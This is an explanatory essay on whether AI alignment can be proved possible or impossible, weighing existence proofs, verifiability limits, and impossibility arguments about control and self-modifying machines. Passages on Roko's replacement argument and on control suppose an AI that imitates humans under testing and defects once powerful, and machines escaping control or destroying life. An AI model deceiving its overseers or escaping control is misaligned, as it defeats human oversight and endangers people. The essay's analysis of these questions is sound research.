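# Can AI alignment be proved possible or impossible?

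## What is being claimed when alignment is called possible or impossible

AI alignment is the problem of getting a machine to reliably pursue the purpose that people have chosen for it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces concern about this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Most alignment research today is practical. People train a system on human judgements, test it, find failures and train it again. A smaller literature is about whether alignment can succeed at all, and whether either answer can be proved. Some papers offer proofs that alignment is impossible and others offer proofs that it is achievable, but many of these don't contradict one another because they use "possible" and "impossible" in different senses.

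In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who argues that nobody can control advanced AI over the long term, asked researchers who call alignment "solvable in principle" to define each term. He had mostly seen them assert it in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy (humans are generally intelligent, and humans can align with humans). He said the claim matters because a research community devoted to an unsolvable problem isn't viable.

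The first answers differed. One respondent meant that an aligned machine exists somewhere in the space of possible mathematical things, whether or not humans can find it, and added, when Ellen pressed, that it could run on a computer in the physical world. Another meant only that some world consistent with the laws of logic contains a solution. He suggested that even if people would have solved alignment only had Abraham Lincoln survived 1865, so that nobody alive today can solve it, it would still be solvable in principle. Ellen's own definition was much more demanding. It required enough control over the machine's components, as they change over time, to guarantee a high probability that its effects never cause human extinction. Someone could accept that alignment is possible in the first two senses and still think it hopeless in Ellen's.

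### The machine and its purpose

Here a machine counts as aligned if it reliably pursues a fixed, chosen purpose. That is too loose to prove anything about, so a theorem needs an alignment property, a precisely stated condition on what the machine does. The choice of property matters more than one might expect. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, collected almost forty published definitions of the AI control problem and its near relations, and one of them, due to a writer named Worley, is a formula. Let U_H and U_A be the numbers that a human H and a machine A assign to outcomes, higher meaning better. Then A is aligned with H if, for all outcomes x and y,

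U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

A machine that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies this seemingly demanding definition, because equal numbers always satisfy ≤. *the hard core of alignment is robustifying rl* gives another definition, which requires a machine smarter than a given human with that human's preferences built in, and notes that scanning and simulating the person's brain would "trivially" meet it. Possibility is easy to prove for a weak property, and so is impossibility for an extravagant one.

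The machines in dispute are generally capable and self-learning, and each feature adds a difficulty. A generally capable machine works across many domains, so nobody can list in advance the situations in which it has to behave well. A self-learning machine keeps changing after its makers have finished it, so the system running next year is not quite the one they checked. Today's language models mostly lack the second feature, because developers train them and then freeze the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. That may change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, presents a model that selects and edits some of its own 27 billion weights. In a commentary of the same name, Stephen Downes (2026) describes a test in which the model was given a broken version of itself to repair.

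Definitions of generality can also include the conclusion they are used to argue for. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes general AI as having many domains of sense and action and an ability to modify itself that cannot be removed. He then adds to the definition that it is undecidable whether the builders alone have fixed all aspects of such a machine's agency. A theorem about "general AI" in this sense does not cover any machine, however capable, whose builders managed to limit how it rewrites itself.

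Whose purpose the machine should pursue is a separate question. It is hard because, as Großmann argues, human values differ between groups, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. The discussion below assumes the purpose has already been chosen, because a proof that machines cannot keep to a fixed purpose would matter regardless of who chose it.

### Four claims and their denials

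In this section, a "capable" machine is one that reaches a given level of capability. For a given alignment property, the claim that alignment is possible can mean at least four things.

The existence claim is that there is a machine that is both capable and aligned. Its denial is that every capable machine is misaligned, which is a very strong claim. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, remarked that the denial covers every possible mind design, including human beings, and that one counterexample would refute it.

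The attainability claim is that some method within people's reach reliably produces machines that are both capable and aligned. To deny it is to claim that no method within reach reliably does so. "Within reach" implies a deadline and a budget, so the attainability claim can be false this decade and true later. Yudkowsky's pessimism is about attainability. His 2022 list of dangers, as quoted in *The Control Problem*, an earlier essay of Ellen's, concerns what people will fail to solve "in practice in time on the first critical try", and he disowns any stronger claim about what is impossible in principle. He has also admitted that when he calls something impossible, he means that he can't see any way to do it, not that he has a proof from stated axioms. Optimists argue about attainability too. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," the alignment researcher Jan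 Leike remarks in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The same article reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will and heavy investment could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, an estimate of a kind that no theorem yields.

The meaning of the verifiability claim depends on the order of its quantifiers. In the strong form, there is one procedure that, for every capable machine, answers "aligned" exactly when the machine is aligned. To deny this is to claim that every procedure gets some capable machine wrong. In the weak form, there is some capable machine that people could show to be aligned. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) deny that any program can check an arbitrary AI, but argue that engineers can build provably aligned AIs from parts they have already proved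 safe. These two claims are consistent because builders can choose which machine to build and don't have to accept an arbitrary one.

The persistence claim is that there is a capable machine that stays aligned at every later time, whatever it learns or encounters and however it changes. The denial is that for every capable machine, there is some time and some course of events after which it is no longer aligned. The time span matters, and Ellen gives two readings of "long term", perpetuity in theory and over a thousand years in practice. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each year, independently of other years. The probability that it never goes wrong falls to zero over unlimited time, but is still about 99.9% after a thousand years. So a theorem that alignment cannot last forever can be true without ruling out alignment for a thousand years.

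Some people think the persistence claim shows that "solving" is the wrong word. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to marriage and geopolitics, which people manage and renegotiate without ever finishing. A commenter replied that an automated system competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating would then be the solution. The reply seems logically right, since the persistence claim lets the machine change as long as the alignment property keeps holding, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such a system.

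| Claim | If someone proves it, still open | If someone refutes it, still open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Attainability, verifiability, persistence | Nothing of interest: the verifier need only reject every capable machine |
| Attainability | Verifiability, persistence | Existence, verifiability, persistence |
| Verifiability (strong form) | Existence, attainability, persistence | Existence, attainability, persistence, and the weak form |
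| Persistence | Attainability, verifiability | Existence, attainability and verifiability for a machine that stays aligned for a limited time |

The table lists attainability as open even when an aligned machine and a perfect verifier both exist. In theory, somebody could then find an aligned machine by checking all programs in order and stopping at the first that is both capable and aligned. But the search could take billions of years, so whether one is attainable in practice remains open.

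Titles and slogans often fail to distinguish the four. When Großmann calls alignment "not solvable", he means that nobody can reliably construct or certify an aligned system across open-ended conditions of use, though he grants that people can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions. He therefore denies attainability and verifiability, but not existence. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a "Proof of Logical Impossibility" and divides it into five barriers, with labels such as "Can't Find It", "Can't Check It" and "Can't Store It". The first of these concerns attainability and the second verifiability. Only the storage barrier seems to challenge existence, and only for machines with limited memory. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* sets out to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. This is a different claim,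 because unpredictable behavior can still stay within known limits. For example, nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move, except that it will be legal.

The easiest mistake is to confuse whether a system will stay safe with whether anyone can know that it will. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can determine, from a system's certified safety today, whether the system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. If he is right, some safe systems may stay safe forever, but there is no general method of telling which ones will.

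### The vocabulary of checking

A simple thermostat can illustrate the terms. It has no memory, reads the temperature as a whole number from 0 to 255 (one byte), and answers "heater on" or "heater off". Its purpose is to keep a room comfortable. One alignment property would be that it answers "on" whenever the reading is below 18 degrees, "off" whenever it is above 22, and either in between. The specification is the written form of that property, used as the standard in a test or proof. It could be a short program that takes a reading and an answer and returns true or false. Melo and colleagues give an AI's specification this same form and call it a judge function. A specification can fail to capture the purpose. This one requires heating at 16 degrees, even if someone sleeping in the room prefers that temperature.

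A verifier is any procedure that takes a machine, here a thermostat, and outputs "aligned" or "not aligned". It is sound if it never passes a misaligned machine, and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every thermostat is sound and one that passes every thermostat is complete. A verifier that tests all 256 readings is both sound and complete. One that tests only twenty is complete, because an aligned thermostat gets all twenty right, but it is not sound, because a misaligned thermostat may fail only on a reading that wasn't tested.

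Those are black-box checks, which use only inputs and outputs. A white-box check also uses the machine's code, or its weights if it is a neural network. For example, a white-box verifier might pass a thermostat only if its whole program is "on below T", with T between 18 and 22. This verifier is sound and very quick, but it is incomplete because it rejects a good thermostat that looks up its answers in a table. White-box access matters even more when the machine has memory. A thermostat that counts the days and reverses its answers after the thousandth will pass all 256 tests in its first week. To detect the reversal, someone must read the program or wait for it to happen.

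A verifier is tractable if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the machine, such as its square or cube. Checking every possible input is not tractable, because the number of cases doubles with each added bit. If the thermostat has ten one-byte sensors, there are 2^80 combinations of readings, or about 10^24, and checking them all at a trillion per second would take some 38,000 years. Melo and colleagues make the same point about a neural network with L bits of input, where the exhaustive check has 2^L cases. The check is certain to reach an answer, but for large L it takes too long to be useful. An undecidable question is harder still, since no single program answers it correctly for every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

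### Proof, evidence and premises

Twenty good readings are evidence that the thermostat meets its specification. Checking all 256, or deriving the result from the text of its program, proves it. Evidence comes in degrees and a later observation can overturn it, while a proof covers every case within its terms. Evidence is unusually hard to rely on in alignment. Mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, but according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), alignment research has to show the *absence* of hazardous behaviour, including behaviour that would appear only under conditions missing from the evaluation. The paper follows the philosopher Karl Popper in advising researchers to treat a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. On this view, the 0.1% of cases a system fails are more informative than its score of 99.9%.

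A proof about the thermostat's program does not prove how the physical thermostat will behave. It follows from the program's text that the thermostat signals "on" below 18 degrees, but whether the room then gets warm depends on the sensor not sitting above a radiator, the switch not sticking and the chip working as its manual describes. No theorem supplies these facts, so someone has to check them. Every proof about a physical machine therefore has the form "if the world is like this, the machine will do that". Großmann raises this objection to schemes for provably safe AI, whose guarantees depend on the specification and on a world model, a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes.

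Impossibility proofs also depend on premises that need empirical support. *designing for perpetual control*, which argues for impossibility, asks other researchers to verify that its logic is consistent and its premises are empirically sound. It describes its central object, a "perpetual learning machine", as an idealisation of a machine that runs for a very, very long time. The theorem can't establish how well supported its premises must be before anyone acts on it, which is a question about the burden of proof.

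### Five kinds of impossibility result

Impossibility theorems also differ in what makes them work. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2024), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorted those that bear on AI into five kinds by mechanism:

- deduction, where the assumption that something exists leads to a contradiction, often by way of a program that refers to itself;
- indistinguishability, where two situations call for different answers and look identical to whoever must answer;
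- induction, where a finite set of observations fits several rules that disagree about unseen cases;
- trade-offs, where no system can fully meet several demands at once, though each is reasonable alone;
- intractability, where a correct procedure exists and needs more time or memory than anyone will have.

The mechanism is a fair guide to which claim is threatened. Deduction and intractability mostly threaten verifiability. Indistinguishability and induction also threaten it when the only access is black-box, and induction bears on attainability too, since training uses finitely many examples. A trade-off can threaten even existence if the conflicting demands are all part of the alignment property, though dropping one of them may make an aligned machine possible again.

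Brcic and Yampolskiy found that certain theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application. They concluded that the deductive ones rule out 100% guarantees of security. That conclusion does not apply to a guarantee of 99.99%. Yampolskiy, writing alone, holds that anything less than complete safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. But this is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it needs a separate argument.

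## Arguments that an aligned machine could exist

The existence claim is the easiest of the four to prove, because a single example would be enough. Several people think they can show that such an example exists. Most of their arguments appeared as blog posts, and many of the best objections are in the comments.

### A table of the right actions

The blogger Roko (2024), in *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence*, was answering people who doubt that an aligned superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, is possible even in principle. A nonconstructive proof shows that something exists without producing it. For example, in a room of 367 people at least two must share a birthday, but the proof doesn't tell anyone which two. Roko's argument has four steps:

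1. Call a state of the world reachable if a group of humans could in principle bring it about with their hands, voices and other means of action. Each reachable state has a list of instructions for getting there, and Roko caps the length of the list, in bits, at the number of neurons in all the human brains on Earth (roughly 7 × 10^20). There are only finitely many lists that short, so there are finitely many reachable states.
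2. If someone ranks a finite set of states from worse to better, at least one state comes top.
3. The top state is reachable, so some sequence of actions leads to it.
4. A finite lookup table, which pairs each possible input with an output, can produce that sequence.

So there is a table that brings about the best outcome humans could reach. It is aligned because it produces the outcome people wanted. Roko also counts it as superintelligent, arguing that any computational process that achieves the best possible outcome should be called that.

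The second step fails if preferences are circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A commenter, xpym, doubted that human preferences are coherent enough to avoid this. Roko replied that alignment means turning a preference ordering into actions, and that the lack of an ordering is a different problem. The reply seems fair when the purpose is taken as given, as it is here.

A commenter called drocta objected, in essence, that Roko's four-step proof doesn't show that the machine it calls a "superintelligence" is one. People who doubt that a superintelligence could be aligned mean something like a machine more intelligent and competent than any human, and Roko's steps never mention intelligence or competence. Similarly, if each of a safe's million possible combinations is written on a separate slip of paper, one slip will open the safe, but that doesn't prove that an expert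 safecracker exists. Roko answered that nobody who uses the word "superintelligence" defines it, and asked what else a superintelligence would need. But a vague word still rules some things out, and drocta seems right that the proof doesn't show alignment to be compatible with any precise version of what the doubters have in mind.

A bigger table partly fixes this. Suppose it has a row for every series of observations the machine could receive, and each row lists what the best possible team of humans would do next. This table can handle surprises, and it is as capable as the team by any test of behaviour. Roko later uses a similar table to argue that an AI can achieve anything a human team can. But the table is aligned only if the team would have been, so the argument now depends mainly on whether a wise and competent enough group of humans is possible.

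The table would also be impossible to build, because even 300 bits of input would require 2^300 rows, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. drocta raised a more general version of this worry. Suppose a region of space has N possible states. Any machine in the region is part of one of those states, but there are 2^N ways to assign a yes or a no to every state, and 2^N is always greater than N. With three states there are eight such functions, so at least five of them have no state that implements them. Roko replied that he had only claimed the function exists. drocta answered that if nobody could possibly implement it, or any other function that would work, then an aligned superintelligence would be impossible in the sense people care about.

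The counting argument doesn't show that the *useful* functions lack an implementation. A single list of 7 × 10^20 bits would fit in a fraction of the world's existing data storage. But the single list seems too much like the slip of paper to count as capable, and the full table, which is capable, is too large to exist. Roko needs a compact program that behaves like the full table. He says that a "functional approximation" of the table would fit in the world, think faster than human brains and give off less waste heat than a team of human advisers. This is plausible if computers can do what brains do, but it isn't part of the proof. Another commenter pointed out that a real machine affects the world through its heat and timing as well as its answers, and Roko conceded that his proof is about a disembodied mathematical object.

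A commenter called mishka objected that the argument is too static, because people want a process that stays acceptable indefinitely rather than one good state, and the machine in that process may be rewriting itself. Mishka suggested it is logically possible that every course of events with a superintelligence carries a high risk of disaster, while some without one do not. For instance, some experiments in quantum gravity might look safe to a very advanced system but destroy everything nearby, and a less intelligent civilisation would never be able to run them. Roko replied that some AI would still avoid the danger, and that the same proof works for processes as well as for states. He is right about the mathematics for a limited period, since there are finitely many histories of bounded length and one of them must be the best. But the proof doesn't exclude the possibility that the best history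 is one in which no capable machine ever operates.

Roko's argument therefore proves the existence claim for mathematical objects and a generous definition of "capable". It proves nothing about attainability, verifiability or persistence.

*The Alignment Trap* claims that the set of safe policies has measure zero, which means roughly that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't contradict Roko, because a set of measure zero can still have infinitely many members, as the whole numbers do among the real numbers. It also doesn't show that a safe policy is impossible to find. A random real number has zero probability of being 3, but people who solve 2x = 6 find x = 3 every time.

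### A machine that refrains from acting

mishka came round to Roko's conclusion by another route. He had defined a superintelligence as something that beats ten billion humans at every endeavour by miles. Roko observed that such a machine would also beat them at *not* doing AI research, and could leave itself unmodified for the lifetime of the universe if that were the task. mishka turned this into what he called an informal theorem. A machine more capable than humans should be better at refraining from using its capabilities. If "aligned" means that the machine does not make things notably worse, then a machine that refrains is aligned.

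The existence claim needs only one capable machine that refrains from harm, though being able to refrain doesn't guarantee that a machine will. Any capable machine would do no harm, apart from giving off some heat, if it had an added rule that discarded all of its outputs. It is less clear whether it would still be capable, and mishka thought that a machine which permanently disabled itself would stop being a superintelligence. It is easier to accept that a machine is still capable if it keeps its abilities but never uses them, like a grandmaster who has given up chess.

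So if capable machines are possible, harmless ones almost certainly are too. But this argument weakens "aligned" so much that an aligned machine need not pursue any purpose. Yudkowsky had already explained why he wants more than that in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that if you only need an object that doesn't do dangerous things, you could try a sponge, but a sponge won't stop another developer from building a dangerous machine six months later. His alignment property requires the machine to carry out a task large enough to prevent that, so an idle machine fails it however clever it is.

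### Fast copies of people

Someone could instead scan a person's brain and run a working copy, called an emulation, on a fast computer. The 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls this an "existence proof for alignment" between a weaker agent and a stronger one. The argument has three premises: a computer can reproduce what a brain does, the copy keeps the original's values, and those values include enough concern for the original. If all three hold, the copy wants much the same things as the original and is more capable because it thinks faster.

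The third premise has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original and would protect her if it became powerful. The post expresses confidence in this version. In the strong version, near-perfect alignment is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts only on what the original wanted before the scan. The post's view is that this is approximately true of some people and not of others. An emulation might well turn on an original who forced it to work constantly for no reward.

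The author expects a copy to drift from its original unless someone deliberately prevents it, and suspects that near-perfect alignment eventually decays into the weak kind. One commenter said that his values had changed over ten years at normal speed, and that he could imagine finding himself horrifying after a few hundred. A mind running at a hundred times human speed would do three hundred years of thinking in three years. The author replied that people usually endorse the changes in their own values. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since the person endorsing them already has the new values.

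Some people hope that an aligned machine would keep itself aligned. In the discussion of Ellen's essay *The Control Problem*, one respondent argued that such a machine would notice its own failure modes and avoid them. Ellen replied that the machine would have to correct itself using an internal model that never fully matches the world. He questioned whether this kind of correction could control the physical side effects of all the machine's parts. If the respondent is right, an argument that an aligned machine could exist is also an argument that it would stay aligned, though a machine that wants to stay aligned could still fail to do so.

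Aligning a machine with one person is also different from aligning it with everyone else. A commenter on the uploading post described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and whose emulation would be dangerous because it was faithful. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, says it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal to the existing order or human population, and humane, but he doesn't assume they would be. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulation would be aligned or mostly aligned "in a sense", but warns that it would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Nobody has observed how a decent person behaves with that much power and isolation.

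The argument makes it plausible that an aligned machine could exist, up to a certain level of capability. Running a person faster doesn't give them every ability another mind could have. The commenter who described the chief executive also imagined a competitor designing minds that hold a million items in working memory, where humans hold about seven. If a machine has to be that capable to count, a fast human is no longer an example. To build an aligned machine, the author proposes training a model to imitate a person from recordings of their brain activity, but admits that this needs a very carefully constructed environment and doesn't know how hard that would be. Learning to predict someone can be harder than simulating them, so training might produce something smarter than the person, with aims of its own.

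### Replacing everyone, one at a time

Roko's other argument, which he calls a theorem, uses many machine copies of people. In *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, he assumes that for every human there could be a machine whose outputs no detector using up to 10^35 computing operations could tell apart from that human's. He defines an AI as aligned if it gives the same probabilities of outcomes as the current system of human government would.

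One argument assumes that each person has a matching machine that no detector can tell from the human. Suppose the American president, at the top of the world's organisation chart, is replaced with the matching machine. If this made a detectable difference to the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that tells the machine from the human. That contradicts the assumption, so there is no detectable difference. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement, until machines fill every position. A second version starts from the best possible team of up to ten billion humans, as judged by some chosen scoring of outcomes, and concludes that machines could do as well as that team.

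One reader objected that individually perfect substitutes might behave unexpectedly as a group, just as a sandpile can collapse after one more grain. Roko replied that each machine has the same distribution of outputs as its human, so the group of machines must have the same distribution as the group of humans. This is right if the individual distributions are identical, but Roko assumed only that nobody can tell them apart, and tiny differences can add up. If each of eight billion replacements shifts the probability of a catastrophe by at most one in a trillion, the total shift is at most 0.8%. If each may shift it by up to one in a billion, the upper bound is eight, which is useless because a probability can't exceed one. The proof therefore needs to state a limit on each difference that is small enough to keep the total small across billions of replacements.

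Most of the discussion was about deception. A machine might imitate a human while people are testing it and stop once it has power, as a con artist might pass a bank's test for trustworthy tellers and then empty the vault. Roko answered that such a machine fails his test, because the test refers to a mathematical property of the machine, like a building's centre of mass, and not to a procedure that anyone carries out. This answer preserves the argument that an aligned machine could exist, but nobody can check whether a machine has the property before giving it power. Roko thinks that people could build the copies by using stronger AI systems to generate training data and keeping the copies small. He admits that it is harder to refute the claim that such machines could exist but no technique will ever produce them.

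His definition of "aligned" is also modest. A commenter pointed out that human organisations are often misaligned with the people they serve, and perfect copies would reproduce this misalignment. Roko thinks that an outcome as good as the one without AI would still be a considerable success. It would be, but someone who wants a machine to pursue a chosen purpose better than governments do would have to rely on the second version and on the quality of the imagined team.

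### People as evidence, and goals as a free choice

All of these arguments except the idle machine rely on humans, and sometimes people cite humans directly as an example. Humans are general intelligences and some of them care about others, so a mind can evidently have both traits. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) accepts our minds as rather convincing proof that general intelligence can exist, but denies that they are evidence that a stable, unified agent can. It argues that minds and political communities unify for a while to overcome external resistance, then fall back into inner conflict.

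People's care for one another is also only partial. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives three examples. Altruists usually care much less about strangers than about themselves. Parents love their children, but much of the apparent alignment comes from parents shaping what their children value. Close friends are somewhat aligned, perhaps because each has a detailed mental model of the other.

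How strongly the example of humans suggests that an aligned machine could exist depends on what alignment requires. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful machine with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and plenty of humans would presumably meet that standard. If alignment requires exact and permanent devotion to someone else's purpose, no human is a clear example. Humans are also weak evidence about much more powerful minds, because nearly everyone we have observed lived among others who could resist them.

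One argument that an aligned machine could exist rests on the orthogonality thesis and doesn't depend on human kindness. In MIRI's version, intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal, roughly one with a short description. People normally cite the thesis as a warning, because it implies that a brilliant machine need not be kind, but it applies to good goals too. A chess program searches for moves that maximise a score, and if a programmer flips the sign of the score, the same search looks for the best way to lose. If every very capable machine could have its goal swapped like this, one possible machine would have the goal that people chose.

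As a proof, this argument is nearly circular, since the thesis already asserts that a capable machine could exist for each suitable goal. The thesis also covers only compact goals. The uploading post suggests that a person's values may be about as complex as the person's mind, in which case the thesis doesn't cover them. The argument is stronger for simple goals, but it shows only that a machine pursuing such a goal could exist, not that the machine would keep the goal over time.

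### The textbook from the future

These arguments don't show how to build an aligned machine. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Roko's first proof, tried to supply a method. A superintelligence would model how a representative sample of humans would judge each possible state of the world, correct for judgements made while drunk or ill, average the results, and treat its own uncertainty pessimistically. Roko was sceptical. He said that searching among twenty local childminders for the best value is probably fine, but that searching every arrangement of matter that fits into eight cubic metres is dangerous, because the winner could be bad in ways nobody understands. Dearnaley replied that the pessimism should grow with the size of the search. Their disagreement was about whether an aligned machine is attainable, which the existence proof doesn't settle.

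Yudkowsky thinks an aligned superintelligence is attainable in principle. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that people could probably build one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He compares these ideas to a change in the activation function used in neural networks. Early networks mostly used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is never more than a quarter. Training sends a correction backwards through the layers and multiplies it by the slope at each one, so ten layers of sigmoids can shrink it to about a millionth (leaving aside the effect of the weights). ReLU, the function max(x, 0), avoids this loss because its slope is 1 for every positive input. The field took decades to adopt it, although it is about as simple as a function can be.

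He expects alignment to have solutions like that, and says scientists could overcome every difficulty he lists if they had a century and unlimited retries. He is pessimistic because researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but the first failure with a sufficiently powerful machine could kill everyone who might have learned from it.

This claim is stronger than the existence claim, because it says that people could build the machine under generous conditions. It is also a conjecture. ReLU shows that a simple method can go unnoticed for decades, which is a reason not to infer impossibility from a long run of failures, but it doesn't show that every hard problem has a simple solution. A textbook from the future might instead explain why a problem can't be solved, as a modern physics textbook would have done for an inventor in 1500 who was trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

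## Arguments that lasting alignment is impossible

### What an impossibility proof needs

Inventors tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and physicists can now reject a new design without studying its mechanism. Suppose a machine takes in no energy from outside, runs in a cycle, and lifts a weight on every turn. At the end of a cycle the machine is back in its starting state, so it holds as much energy as before. But the weight has gained energy, so the total energy has increased, which contradicts the conservation of energy.

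This proof has the three parts that every impossibility proof needs: a goal (useful work on every cycle, forever), a class of permitted means (machines that take in no energy from outside), and a premise that every member of the class obeys (conservation of energy). If any part changes, the conclusion may fail. A clock wound by changes in air pressure can run for years because it takes in energy from outside. Similarly, nobody can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but two marks on the ruler make it possible.

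People often told Yudkowsky that a friendly AI was impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break its constraints. He replied in 2008, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that claims of impossibility are about "every single approach that anyone ever has or ever will think up". His examples were the claims that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine, get useful energy from nuclear reactions or fly to the Moon. The failure of every known design couldn't establish any of these claims, because it was no evidence of a law that ruled out unknown designs too. The objection about rewriting code also fails to rule out every design, since an AI that can remove a constraint doesn't necessarily want to.

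Yudkowsky also described what a real proof of impossibility would have to show. It could show that no AI can modify itself over many rounds while people know that its goals are stable and that the total probability of failure is low. Or it could show that nobody can link an AI's decisions, with the same confidence, to the consequences its programmers intended. Because the goal in both cases is a low probability of failure rather than zero, proving that something will occasionally go wrong isn't enough.

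Impossibility is easy to prove when the goal is more demanding. Yampolskiy quotes a theorem that the "global control problem", preventing every advanced AI from escaping human control, has no solution. In the proof, someone takes a program that has been proved safe, removes its safety features and distributes the result. This is a good reason to worry about misuse, but the original program is still safe.

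### Does safety need total control?

Yampolskiy's own proof concerns four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy argues that none of these can guarantee both safety and control.

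He argues against explicit control by imagining a machine that is given the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. So no machine can follow every possible order. This is correct, but failing to follow an order can be harmless, as when a car answers "I can't do that" and stays parked. Designers could also avoid the paradox by restricting the car to orders like "stop" and "turn left", which don't refer to other orders. The car that stops on the highway is better evidence that explicit control is dangerous, and that example doesn't involve the paradox.

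In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He argues that these improved humans would have different values from ours, and might even decide that nobody should have children. The AI would therefore have to force their values on us or replace us with people who accept them. He adds that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. This last claim seems wrong, because a doctor can share her patient's wish to live and still be useful by knowing more about medicine.

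Under delegated control, people are no longer in charge. But Yampolskiy himself says that losing control to AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk, so losing control doesn't settle whether people would be safe.

Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes, and concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". But the extremes fail for different reasons, and a compromise need not fail for either one. If a car obeys every order except those that would cause a crash, its passenger gives up total control but loses only the ability to crash. Yampolskiy accepts that a compromise could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, and rejects it as a solution only because he demands complete safety.

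He also quotes an argument by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby about regulators that respond only to errors, as a thermostat does. If the room never strayed from its target temperature, the thermostat would get no information about the cold outside and couldn't respond to it. So no regulator of this kind can be perfect. Unlike the order to disobey, this argument rests on a limit on a whole class of useful machines. But it proves only that the temperature must vary a little, and people are comfortable when it stays within half a degree of the target.

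### Selection among machine parts

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Ellen argue that even a machine that starts out aligned will eventually kill everyone. They call the argument substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material that a machine is made of. It concerns machinery that no longer needs people, because it learns, maintains itself and produces its own parts. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, gives nine steps:

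1. Any system can sense, model and influence only part of its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself causes effects that even it can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects will be new parts that promote growth more than the machine intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
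6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. So the machines eventually destroy all biological life, whatever values they started with.

This can happen without any part having a goal. If a software update makes a factory controller order slightly more copies of itself, there will be more such controllers next year. The summary compares this to cancer, where the immune system suppresses most abnormal cells but a few survive and kill the body. Its example for the seventh step is making silicon wafers, which takes temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to humans. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with life is impossible in principle, and that the only way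 to be safe is not to build one.

Critics object that an aligned machine would notice the drift and stop it. One commenter said that the argument seemed to require an "incompetent superintelligence", and another that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by devoting extra resources to backups. Defenders reply that error correction works well for bits, but that nobody can list in advance all the errors that could occur in an automated economy. They also argue that backups help less when the software keeps changing, and that making the machine more intelligent means adding components, which adds interactions to monitor.

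Both sides agree that the fifth step is the crux. The summary illustrates it with two physical systems. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the random movements of its molecules average out, but small errors in predicting three bodies that orbit each other grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, a machine can't predict the effects of its actions far ahead.

But a system can be controllable even if nobody can predict its behavior far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit, and its operators keep it there with small engine burns every few weeks. Suppose an error of size e grows by a factor g between checks, each correction leaves a fraction r of it, and new errors of size n then arrive. The next error is rge + n. If errors double between checks and each correction removes 90%, rg is 0.2 and the error settles at n/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25n.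 If each correction removes only 40%, rg is 1.2 and the error grows without limit. The fifth step amounts to the claim that every self-sufficient machine has some dangerous kind of error for which rg is at least 1.

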